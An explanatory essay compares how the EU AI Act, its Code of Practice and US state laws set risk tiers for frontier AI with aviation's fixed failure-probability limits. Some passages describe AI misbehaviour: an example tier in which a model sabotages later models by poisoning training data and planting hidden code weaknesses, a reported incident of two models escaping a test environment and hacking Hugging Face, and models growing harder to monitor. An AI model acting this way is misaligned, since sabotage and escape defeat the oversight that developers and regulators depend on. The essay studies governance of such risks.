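# Tiers of intolerable risk for frontier AI, and why AI has no accepted risk level as aviation, energy and telecoms do

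## What is a risk tier, and what does "intolerable absent safeguards" mean?

A risk tier is one of a ranked set of categories, fixed in advance and used to decide which safeguards an AI model needs. Governments and AI companies apply tiers to frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. These models could help people mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and some researchers fear that later ones could escape human control. Risk in one tier is usually described as "intolerable absent safeguards", or intolerable unless adequately mitigated, which means that a developer may go ahead only once safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Safeguards include limits on a model's behaviour, restrictions on who can use it and protection against theft.

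Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies have strong incentives to call a risk acceptable in hindsight, so it matters that the tiers are set beforehand. A developer with a finished model and a launch date will find it harder to do this if it has already published its tiers. Tiers also show the public how much risk society is accepting from AI and what companies are doing about it, according to *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on an expert meeting convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

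### Probability and severity

The EU's 2024 AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). This is the usual definition in safety engineering, and it means that dangers can't be ranked by severity alone.

Two cases from the Oxford memo show why. In the first, a 1% chance of serious harm and an 85% chance of minor harm both count as acceptable. In the second, the chances rise to 5% and 95%, and both count as unacceptable. The serious harm is the same in both cases, so a severity scale would rank it the same at 1% and 5%. It would also rank any serious harm above any minor one, but here a 95% chance of minor harm is unacceptable and a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable. Caputo and colleagues chose the percentages only to illustrate the method, and nobody has proposed them as limits.

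The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them, so a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and the certainty of 10 deaths both give an expected toll of 10. But this hides the difference between one catastrophe and many small accidents, which may matter to a regulator. According to Koessler and colleagues, limits on deaths therefore more often take the form of several pairs of values. Engineers plot these on an F/N diagram, which sets the frequency of accidents (F) against the number of people they kill (N). Coarser scales use ranges, such as 1–5% or 10,000–100,000 deaths, or words such as "likely" and "severe", though regulators seem very rarely to rely on words alone.

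### Which models the EU rules cover

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The main examples are the large language models behind today's chatbots. As a working rule, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This rule has exceptions in both directions, because the actual test is whether the model can perform a wide range of tasks.

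Some of these models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, which is risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the definition is relative. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale, from the developer through the businesses that build on the model. The definition specifies no probability or number of deaths, and a model can fall under it before anyone has estimated how likely it is to do damage.

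Because comparing capabilities takes time, the Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion) has high-impact capabilities. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, unless it persuades the Commission that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these duties, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

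The presumption survived the 2026 amendments to the Act. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still has 10^25 and marks no change to it, but there is considerable pressure to revise the figure. France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare their own firms, the news service MLex reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By spring 2026, tens of models were about to pass the threshold and the Commission had still not committed to moving it, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the figure when technical progress makes that necessary. Until it does, more and more models that are no longer at the frontier will pass the threshold, which does not distinguish the most dangerous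 models from the rest.

### Four places to draw a line

The 10^25 figure is a compute threshold, based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Its great advantage is that a developer can work out this amount before training begins. But computation only roughly predicts what a model can do, which in turn only roughly predicts the harm that will follow. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny and some early precautions, but not to decide whether a model is safe to release.

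A capability threshold is more closely tied to the harm. It is defined by what a model can do, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Most company frameworks rely on capability thresholds because developers can test for them. But the same ability can be more or less dangerous depending on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society has prepared.

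A risk threshold takes those circumstances into account because it limits how likely a harm of a given size may be. For instance, it might require that a model not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a stated amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. This is the right kind of limit in principle, since it applies directly to what people worry about, but Koessler and colleagues judged in 2024 that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions.

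A threshold can also be set by the severity of an outcome alone, whatever its probability. The AI Act does this when it defines a "serious incident", which includes a person's death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This works well for incident reports, because the event has already happened, but a decision about a future model also needs to account for how likely the harm is. Company thresholds have tended to focus on severity too. Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly asked whether a capability could possibly lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. Such thresholds can be too strict where limited access or good defences would have prevented the harm.

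Capability and risk thresholds can work together. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is too much. Analysts then build a risk model, which describes the steps from an AI model's abilities to a harm and gives an estimate for each step. They work backwards through those steps to estimate the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit without safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers need only check whether a new AI model has reached it. The threshold can be no more reliable than the risk model, which will be incomplete because a general-purpose technology can lead to harm in far more ways than anyone can list.

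The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of expert discussions at the AI Action Summit, notes that none of these terms has a universally accepted definition. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for what Koessler and colleagues class as capability thresholds, because OpenAI defined them by what a model can do. Readers who see "risk threshold" in a company document can check whether it comes with a probability.

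### Before and after safeguards

Inherent risk is the risk a model poses without safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. Suppose a model without safeguards has a 5% chance of leading to some serious harm, and its safeguards would prevent the harm in four out of five of those cases. The inherent risk is 5% and the residual risk is 1%. By the Oxford memo's illustrative figures, the safeguards move the model from unacceptable to acceptable.

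"Intolerable absent safeguards" describes inherent risk, meaning the risk before any safeguards are applied. The idea gained currency in May 2024, when the UK government announced that 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) ask each company to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". If a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue only if it assesses that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below that threshold. If no safeguards can do so, the company must not develop or deploy the model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, adopts the same conditional idea.

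A ban applies however good the safeguards are. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for AI systems, and the highest, "unacceptable risk", consists of nine practices that the Act prohibits, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. A developer cannot make a social scoring system lawful by showing that its safeguards are good, but under the Seoul commitments a developer can release a model with dangerous biological knowledge by showing this.

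Koessler and colleagues explain that two risk thresholds create three tiers: risk that is acceptable without further measures, risk that is acceptable only with specific measures, and risk that is unacceptable under any circumstances. "Intolerable absent safeguards" describes the middle tier.

The residual risk therefore depends on whether the safeguards hold. If there is an even chance that attackers find a way to switch off the same model's safeguards altogether, the residual risk is the average of 5% and 1%, or 3%, which is three times what the developer had counted on. Caputo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that attackers could remove or get around existing safeguards. They concluded that extremely capable models might belong in an unacceptable tier whatever protections their developers add, at least until those protections become much harder to defeat.

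### A four-tier scale

The Oxford memo illustrates a full scheme with four tiers of risk: acceptable, risky, dangerous and unacceptable. Each tier has its own safeguards. Some apply to every model in the tier, and others are meant to move a model to a lower tier. A model can leave even the top tier if safeguards reduce its risk enough, so "unacceptable" has a weaker meaning in the memo than in the AI Act's list of banned practices.

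A model's risk tier can change several times. Developers can assign a provisional tier before training starts by forecasting the model's abilities from the computation and data they plan to use. Some measures should begin then, above all protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Tests during and after training then confirm or correct the tier. The tier can also change after release, because a newly discovered way around the safeguards or a skilled new group of attackers can raise the risk even if the model stays the same.

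The memo leaves open who should choose the safeguards. Developers could choose the cheapest measures that reduce the risk enough, which would reward them for inventing cheaper ones. Or a regulator could prescribe certain measures for each tier regardless of cost. Caputo and colleagues think prescribing measures may be better while the science is young, or if regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against safety.

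Measurement error is a problem under either approach. A capability test gives only a lower bound, because somebody more persistent might get a working attack out of a model when the testers could not. The memo therefore calls for safety margins, so that a borderline model goes into the higher tier. The margins should be wider where measurement is poorer or the tier is more serious. For some dangers, such as damage to the information environment, the memo's contributors doubted that numbers would work at all. They suggested describing a harmful scenario in advance, with its full realisation as the top tier and partial signs of it as the lower ones.

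The memo does not define the boundaries between tiers. It holds that the number of tiers and the cutoffs between them should depend on how much risk society will tolerate, and that nobody has yet determined how society should make that choice. US aviation rules, by contrast, set the limit for a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour, and the nuclear, electricity and telecoms sectors have their own reference levels. Regulators and developers have no shared number for frontier AI. Some participants in the OECD discussions attributed this to the technology's novelty, its short record of incidents and its many possible uses. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it, so novelty alone cannot be the explanation.

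## What do laws now require of risk tiers?

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not mention tiers or explain how to decide when a risk is low enough. Developers that sign the Act's Code of Practice promise to define risk tiers, use them to judge whether a model's risks are acceptable, and hold the model back if they are not. The Code lets each developer choose the acceptable level; its drafters considered a common scale but dropped it. California and New York have put figures on the size of a catastrophe but set no limit on how likely one can be.

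### How the EU wording changed

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, chose independent experts to write the Code. They began in October 2024 and published three drafts, taking comments on each from companies, academics and civil society groups. The final version came out in July 2025.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) would have required developers to sort dangerous capabilities, dangerous tendencies (such as deception) and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity". At least one tier had to mark the point at which risk would be "considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", a phrase that closely follows the Seoul commitments of six months earlier. Developers would also have had to list safeguards for each tier that would at least keep risk below the intolerable level,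 and explain how they would reduce the risk further.

The drafters left the tiers unsettled. Beneath the measure, they listed open questions, including what the tiers would be and whether there was "already a nascent standard or a consensus forming". They also asked whether "severity" might confuse people, since risk in the AI Act depends on probability as well. Their concern was justified, because the measure called for sorting by severity but described the top tier by its "level of risk". A developer could have read the tiers as based on severity alone or on probability too.

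The second draft, which the European Commission dates to 19 December 2024, replaced "tiers of severity" with "risk tiers" and "intolerable" with "unacceptable". The first change dealt with the confusion over severity. The drafters did not explain the second change in their notes on that part of the draft, but they may have made it because, as they wrote elsewhere, they wanted the measures on risk assessment to match existing risk management standards. A drawback of "unacceptable" is that the AI Act already uses "unacceptable risk" for its outright bans.

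The second draft also came closer to a common level than any other version. Developers were to define their tiers, where possible, on a "fixed and comparable scale" shared by all signatories, and to follow any guidance from the AI Office, including on which level of risk was unacceptable. The AI Office could therefore have published a level and expected every signatory to adopt it. The draft's proposed performance indicator was much weaker. It was the percentage of identified risks for which a developer had defined and explained an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100%. A developer could have met that target with tiers set so high that no model would ever reach them.

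The third draft, released on 11 March 2025 according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), dropped the common scale. In their notes to *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), the drafters explained that the scale contradicted the freedom they had given developers to define tiers in different ways. One developer could define a tier by what a model can do, another by a harmful scenario and a third by expected losses in euros. Putting these on one scale requires a risk model that converts abilities into harm, and such models were, and still are, immature. At this stage, the drafters chose to give up the scale rather than narrow the choice of definitions.

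After complaints that tiers did not suit every danger, the drafters also made them compulsory only for a selected list. Developers had been expected to estimate when their models would reach each tier, but commenters pointed out that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict than capabilities, so in the third draft the drafters asked only for forecasts of capabilities. They dropped the performance indicators altogether and wrote in that draft's opening statement that they had sharpened the reporting duties instead.

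The third draft gives two examples of tiers. The drafters stressed that these illustrate the structure of a tier and do not endorse its content. In the first, on cyberattacks, a model reaches the unacceptable tier if it can completely automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no more than the cost of human experts. Before a model got that far, its developer would need to meet SL4, a demanding level on the research organisation RAND's scale of protection against theft. The draft adds that such protection does not yet exist.

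In the other example, which concerns loss of control, the unacceptable tier is a model that sabotages later models by poisoning their training data and planting hidden weaknesses in code. The developer must use monitoring, further training and other controls to keep its models from ever reaching this tier, whereas the cyberattack tier is intolerable only without safeguards. The draft's definition covers both because it describes a risk as unacceptable "particularly" in the absence of safeguards. Neither example includes a probability.

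### What the final Code requires

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, final text, July 2025) requires every developer that signs it to identify a model's systemic risks, analyse each one, and decide whether they are acceptable before putting the model on the market. If they are not, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process. The developer also runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training computation or a wider group of users.

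The developer must always consider four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also look for others. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the AI model, and builds a risk model from the results.

Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm. The estimate "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so it doesn't need to contain a number. The Code's examples include a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros.

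The Code's third draft was firmer, requiring numbers "where possible and appropriate" and allowing developers to rely on qualitative estimates alone only where numbers were inadequate for the type of risk. The final Code does not rank the formats, but it requires "at least state-of-the-art" methods. If numerical estimates become normal practice, the AI Office could reasonably argue that a developer using only words no longer meets that standard. For now, two developers can both comply even if one reports a 2% chance of €500 million in damage and the other reports a "moderate" risk, which makes it impossible to tell from the two reports which model is more dangerous.

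Under Measure 4.1, tiers must be measurable and based on a model's capabilities. Developers can add other elements, such as a model's tendencies or an estimate of risk, but they can no longer define a tier by expected harm alone, as the third draft would have allowed. The drafters did not restore the common scale, although the old objection to it is now much weaker because tiers that all describe capabilities are much easier to compare than the earlier mixture.

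The final Code also has no "unacceptable tier" and instead requires developers to include at least one tier that the model has not reached. Suppose a developer has three tiers for cyberattacks: a model helps a novice carry out known attacks, it finds and exploits new weaknesses in well-defended systems, or it runs a whole campaign by itself. A model in the second tier satisfies the rule because it has not reached the third. Once a model reaches the third, the developer must define a fourth. The developer therefore always has a higher tier to serve as a warning, and must also forecast when its models will reach that tier. But the next tier may not represent intolerable risk, and might only require somewhat better safeguards.

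The Code still uses the idea of unacceptable risk. Developers must describe and justify how they will use their tiers to decide whether each risk, and the model's overall risk, is acceptable. If tiers don't suit a risk, they can use other criteria, except for the four risks that every developer must consider.

When the developer compares a model with its criteria, it must leave a safety margin. The Code gives three reasons why a model might be more dangerous than it looks. Its abilities may improve after the assessment. The assessment may be unreliable, either because the tests failed to bring out everything the model can do (under-elicitation) or because similar assessments have proved inaccurate. People, or the model itself, may get around the safeguards.

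Suppose a tier begins at a 60% success rate on a set of hacking tasks and a new model scores 50%. If better prompting raised earlier models' scores by 15 points in the months after release, the developer should assume that this one will reach 65% and enter the tier. A developer without such a record has to judge how wide the margin should be, because the Code requires only that it be "appropriate".

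Measure 4.2 allows a developer to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment before proceeding. It may also have to restrict the model, keep it off the market or recall it. The duty covers development as well as release, so a developer can't avoid it by keeping a dangerous model for its own use.

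Measure 4.2 of the final text keeps the idea of "intolerable absent safeguards" but not the word "intolerable". In the first draft, developers were expected to reduce risk beyond the minimum, and in the third they were to consider further safeguards even when a risk was already acceptable. Measure 4.2 has no such step, so a developer may proceed once it has judged a risk acceptable.

Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report. The report must justify in detail why the risks are accepted, including the safety margins, and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also compare the risk with and without safeguards, using the results of tests that tried to bring out the model's full abilities. The AI Office also gets the results of the relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each, and can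 ask for more.

### What the Code leaves to the developer

A signatory has to follow a fairly strict procedure, but it chooses the level at which it must stop. For example, two developers could use the same three tiers for cyberattacks, but one might decide that a model in the first tier is unacceptable unless only vetted customers can use it, while the other applies that condition only in the third tier. Both have measurable tiers based on capabilities, can write a justification, and must stop when their own criteria require it. Yet they could get identical test results from identical models and reach opposite decisions about a public release.

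The AI Office could object that the second developer's tiers are not "appropriate", but it would have no official risk level to compare them with. Commitment 4 of the Code, which covers risk acceptance, does not set one either. It requires developers to show that their criteria keep risks acceptable, but those same criteria determine which risks count as acceptable. Without an external standard, a developer can show that it has been consistent and careful, but not that it has accepted the right amount of risk.

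Judging overall risk is even harder. A developer with numerical estimates could try to combine the chances of a cyber disaster and a biological one, allowing for overlap. But ratings such as "moderate" and "low" cannot be added, and the Code does not explain how to combine them.

A developer also does not need anyone else's agreement to proceed, but it must describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence that decision. The drafters noted in the third draft that a similar duty there did not require the developer to have outside input or authorisation, only to disclose whether it had any.

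This freedom has some limits. The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, so a developer whose tiers were much laxer than its competitors' might find them difficult to defend. The AI Office is well placed to compare tiers, because signatories must give it their unredacted frameworks within five business days of confirming them. Over time, this could make developers' tiers more similar. But the comparison is only with other developers, so if competition led all of them to accept more risk, the state of the art would become laxer too, and no signatory would stand out.

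The drafters had reasons for leaving so much open. The final Code describes the search for effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge", and from the start the drafters wanted rules that people could update quickly as the technology changed. A level fixed in 2025 might have been badly wrong for the models of 2026. That is a good argument for keeping a number out of the Code, but a weaker one against letting the AI Office issue and revise a number separately, which the second draft had allowed.

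### Enforcement since August 2026

*Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers that do not sign the Code can show by other means that they comply with the Act. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs. They took effect in August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them for the first year.

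The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order a developer to correct a problem, and impose fines, according to a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

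The power to evaluate models may matter most for risk tiers, because the AI Office can now check a developer's report that its model has not reached a tier. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) described the new powers as making Brussels the world's top AI regulator. Staffing may limit how often the office can make these checks. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported a few days before the powers took effect that the unit holding them had 36 staff. Those staff have to oversee companies that release new models every few weeks.

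An early case showed how much the EU depends on companies' disclosures. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints from the public, for businesses that build on the models, and for whistleblowers.

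The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) reported that in November the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could be directly relevant to the tiers, because a developer that can no longer monitor a model properly needs a wider safety margin.

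The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. In their letter, which Uuk summarised, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, and to follow up its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. This is a fair criticism of the decision under Commitment 4, where the developer sets the criteria, judges the results and writes the justification. Better verification would catch a developer that understated its model's abilities, but it would not show whether the developer had put its tiers in the right place, because the Commission has no risk level of its own to check them against.

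Official guidance could provide one, or at least explain what makes a tier "appropriate". The European Commission has begun to publish detailed interpretations of the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, covers Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It analyses the commitment's wording and purpose, draws on practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives developers a checklist. Nothing similar seems to have appeared for Commitment 4. The AI Office does discuss the safety measures with signatories in a joint taskforce, which met for the fourth time in July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

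### Deaths and dollars in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Unlike the EU's Code, it quantifies how severe an outcome must be. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

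California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law allows several tiers of thresholds but doesn't require them. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The state can therefore enforce a developer's tiers but doesn't set them, so a developer with lax tiers is less exposed to the penalty than one with strict tiers.

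New York's RAISE Act started out stricter in one respect. The bill that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm", which it defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it close to California's law.

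California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion describe the size of a harm, but an accepted level of risk also has to limit how likely that harm may be. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing an incident that kills 60 people, and another has a 1 in 10 million chance. Both incidents would exceed California's threshold, though the first model is a million times more likely to cause one. The word "material" presumably excludes the second model, but the law does not define the probability at which a risk becomes material. "Unreasonable", in the original New York bill, had the same gap. A court might eventually decide what these words mean in a particular case, but probably after something had gone wrong, which would be too late for the developer to design the model to meet the limit.

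The line can also exclude incidents that together kill more people. If a third model contributed to 20 separate incidents a year and each killed 40 people, 800 people would die annually without any single incident reaching 50 deaths. This is not necessarily a mistake, since legislators may want to concentrate on sudden disasters and leave smaller accidents to other laws. A severity line suits that purpose well because developers can use it to identify which dangers their frameworks have to cover.

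On an F/N diagram, California has in effect set a value for N, the number of deaths, but not for F, the frequency. To set F, legislators would need to choose a probability and specify what it applies to, such as each model or all the models on the market together. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 per year for each model, and 100 models were each independently at that limit, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 1 in 100.

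## How did aviation arrive at one in a billion?

For large passenger aircraft, the main US rule on system failures is section 25.1309 of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) airworthiness standards, which covers most of an aircraft's systems. The worse the effects of a failure, the rarer the manufacturer must show it to be, and a failure that would kill several people should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. British regulators working on Concorde arrived at this figure by combining a historical accident rate with a rough estimate and an arbitrary assumption.

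### Severity classes and their limits

Section 25.1309 applies to "failure conditions", which are states caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. The same failure condition can have many causes. The FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sorts the failure conditions that affect safety into four classes and gives each class a maximum average probability per flight hour.

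| Class | Typical effects | Probability term | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 (10^-3) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 (10^-5) |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million (10^-7) |
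| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion (10^-9) |

The limit becomes 100 times stricter with each class. Manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability for minor conditions, because the FAA assumes that normal industry practice is good enough. The other limits are approximate, since data on component failures are rarely precise. For a catastrophic condition, a calculated probability of three in a billion can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion.

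The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the binding text, which defines the probability terms only in words. An "extremely improbable" condition is one "not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all airplanes" of a type. The numbers appear in the guidance, which has no legal force, and a manufacturer may propose another way to comply. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same classes and figures. The two agencies have worked to align their rules so that a manufacturer selling in both markets does not have to prove the same design safe twice.

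A rough calculation shows that the number is consistent with the wording. If an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet will fly 90 million hours. A failure condition with a probability of one in a billion per hour would have about a 9% chance of happening at least once in that time.

The classes also depend on judgement. When the FAA revised the rule, Canada's regulator argued that any death should make a condition catastrophic. The FAA declined because this would have departed from long-standing practice and from the European definitions. The hazardous class refers to a "small number" of deaths, and the FAA dropped a proposed note defining this as one death. Manufacturers had objected that the note was too strict, and the FAA accepted that they had traditionally set the boundary differently depending on the size of the aircraft and the fleet.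 A failure that might kill two or three passengers could therefore be hard to classify, although its class changes the limit by a factor of 100.

### The arithmetic behind the number

In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours. They attributed roughly 10% of these to the design of aircraft systems, so they reasoned that the systems on a new aircraft should cause a severe accident no more than once in 10 million flight hours.

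That limit applied to all of an aircraft's catastrophic failure conditions together, which made it hard to use. Nobody could tell whether a design met it until engineers had analysed every system and added up the results, and the regulators found this onerous and somewhat impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total:

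1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

An engineer responsible for one system could now check it against a fixed limit without waiting for other engineers' results. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, and guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, EASA's predecessor, set out the same reasoning.

The three inputs were not equally reliable. The accident rate came from experience, but the 10% share was a rough estimate, and the European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, acknowledged that the figure of 100 conditions was "assumed, arbitrarily". If an aircraft instead had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause a severe accident every million hours, which was the original rate for all causes combined.

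The derivation also contains a value judgement. *AMJ 25.1309* called it "reasonable" that systems on new aircraft should cause serious accidents no more often than those on existing ones. In effect, regulators made the risk passengers already faced the upper limit for the future. They did not need to work out from first principles how many deaths would be acceptable, because millions of people were already choosing to fly.

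The figures have not changed since Concorde, even though aircraft have become far more complex. The FAA justifies keeping them by saying that the safety of systems in service has remained acceptable. This is a better argument than the original arithmetic, but it supports the whole method of certification, of which the number is only one part. The figures help engineers judge designs, and the FAA stresses that they are not targets or forecasts for the accident rate.

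### How a manufacturer shows compliance

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can test a system long enough to observe a failure rate this low. Engineers instead break each catastrophic condition into more common failures they can measure, and calculate how often those would coincide.

They begin with a functional hazard assessment, early in the design. They list what the aircraft and its systems have to do, ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong, and assign every resulting failure condition to a class. They rely on experience and judgement for this, supported where necessary by tests and simulations. The class determines how much work follows. For a major condition, a good service record on similar aircraft or an analysis without numbers may be enough. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally require a detailed analysis with a calculation.

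Engineers often use a fault tree for that calculation. They put the failure condition at the top and work down through the combinations of events that could cause it, until they reach individual components. They also work up from each component to see what its failure would do. Where possible, they take failure rates from the service history of the same or similar parts.

Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and that losing both would be catastrophic. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both during a one-hour flight is 1 in 10 billion, well within the one-in-a-billion limit. But if one in every thousand failures of the first computer also disables the second, perhaps because they share a power supply, the chance rises to about 1 in 100 million, which is ten times too high. Engineers therefore put much of their effort into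 checking for common causes. They look at equipment installed close together, outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and design or maintenance mistakes that could affect several parts at once.

Hidden failures are another difficulty, because a broken backup may go unnoticed for many flights. In an FAA example, an accident requires two parts to fail. The first fails once in 10 million hours, so it has a 1 in 4 million chance of failing during a 2.5-hour flight. The second fails four times in a million hours without anybody noticing, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so there is up to a 1 in 250 chance that it has already failed. The chance of both failures is therefore up to one in a billion per flight.

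This design meets the overall limit but does not comply with the 2024 rule. The rule covers cases where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. In those cases, the chance that the hidden failure is present may not exceed 1 in 1,000. Checking the second part every 250 hours would make the design comply. The FAA added this requirement after accidents and incidents involving hidden failures. Without it, an aircraft could meet the overall limit and still fly for long periods one failure away from a catastrophe.

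A separate rule, more important than any of these calculations, is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. A manufacturer can't justify relying on one valve by calculating that it will break only once in a trillion hours. The few exceptions are for failures that any experienced engineer would agree won't happen, and the FAA doesn't allow manufacturers to use probabilities to make that case. A calculated probability of one in a billion is also not enough if experience suggests that the condition can occur.

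### Software gets a level of rigour

Fault trees work well for parts that wear out or break at fairly steady rates, but software doesn't fail this way. A programming error produces the same wrong result whenever the same circumstances arise, and it can affect every aircraft in the fleet and every backup computer running the same code. Testing cannot rule out such errors in a complex system, because engineers may be unable to identify all its possible states, or there may be too many to test.

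The FAA therefore accepts what it calls development assurance. The manufacturer follows a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors, and the process must be stricter where an error could do more harm. For software, the FAA recognises DO-178C, the current version of a standard published by the industry body RTCA. It has five levels that match the severity classes. Level A is for software that could cause or contribute to a catastrophic condition, B is for hazardous conditions, C for major, D for minor, and E for software with no effect on safety.

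Level A requires developers to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for Level D. Developers must trace requirements to the code and its tests, and people who did not do the work must check much of it. Tests at Level C must run every statement in the program, and tests at Level A must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

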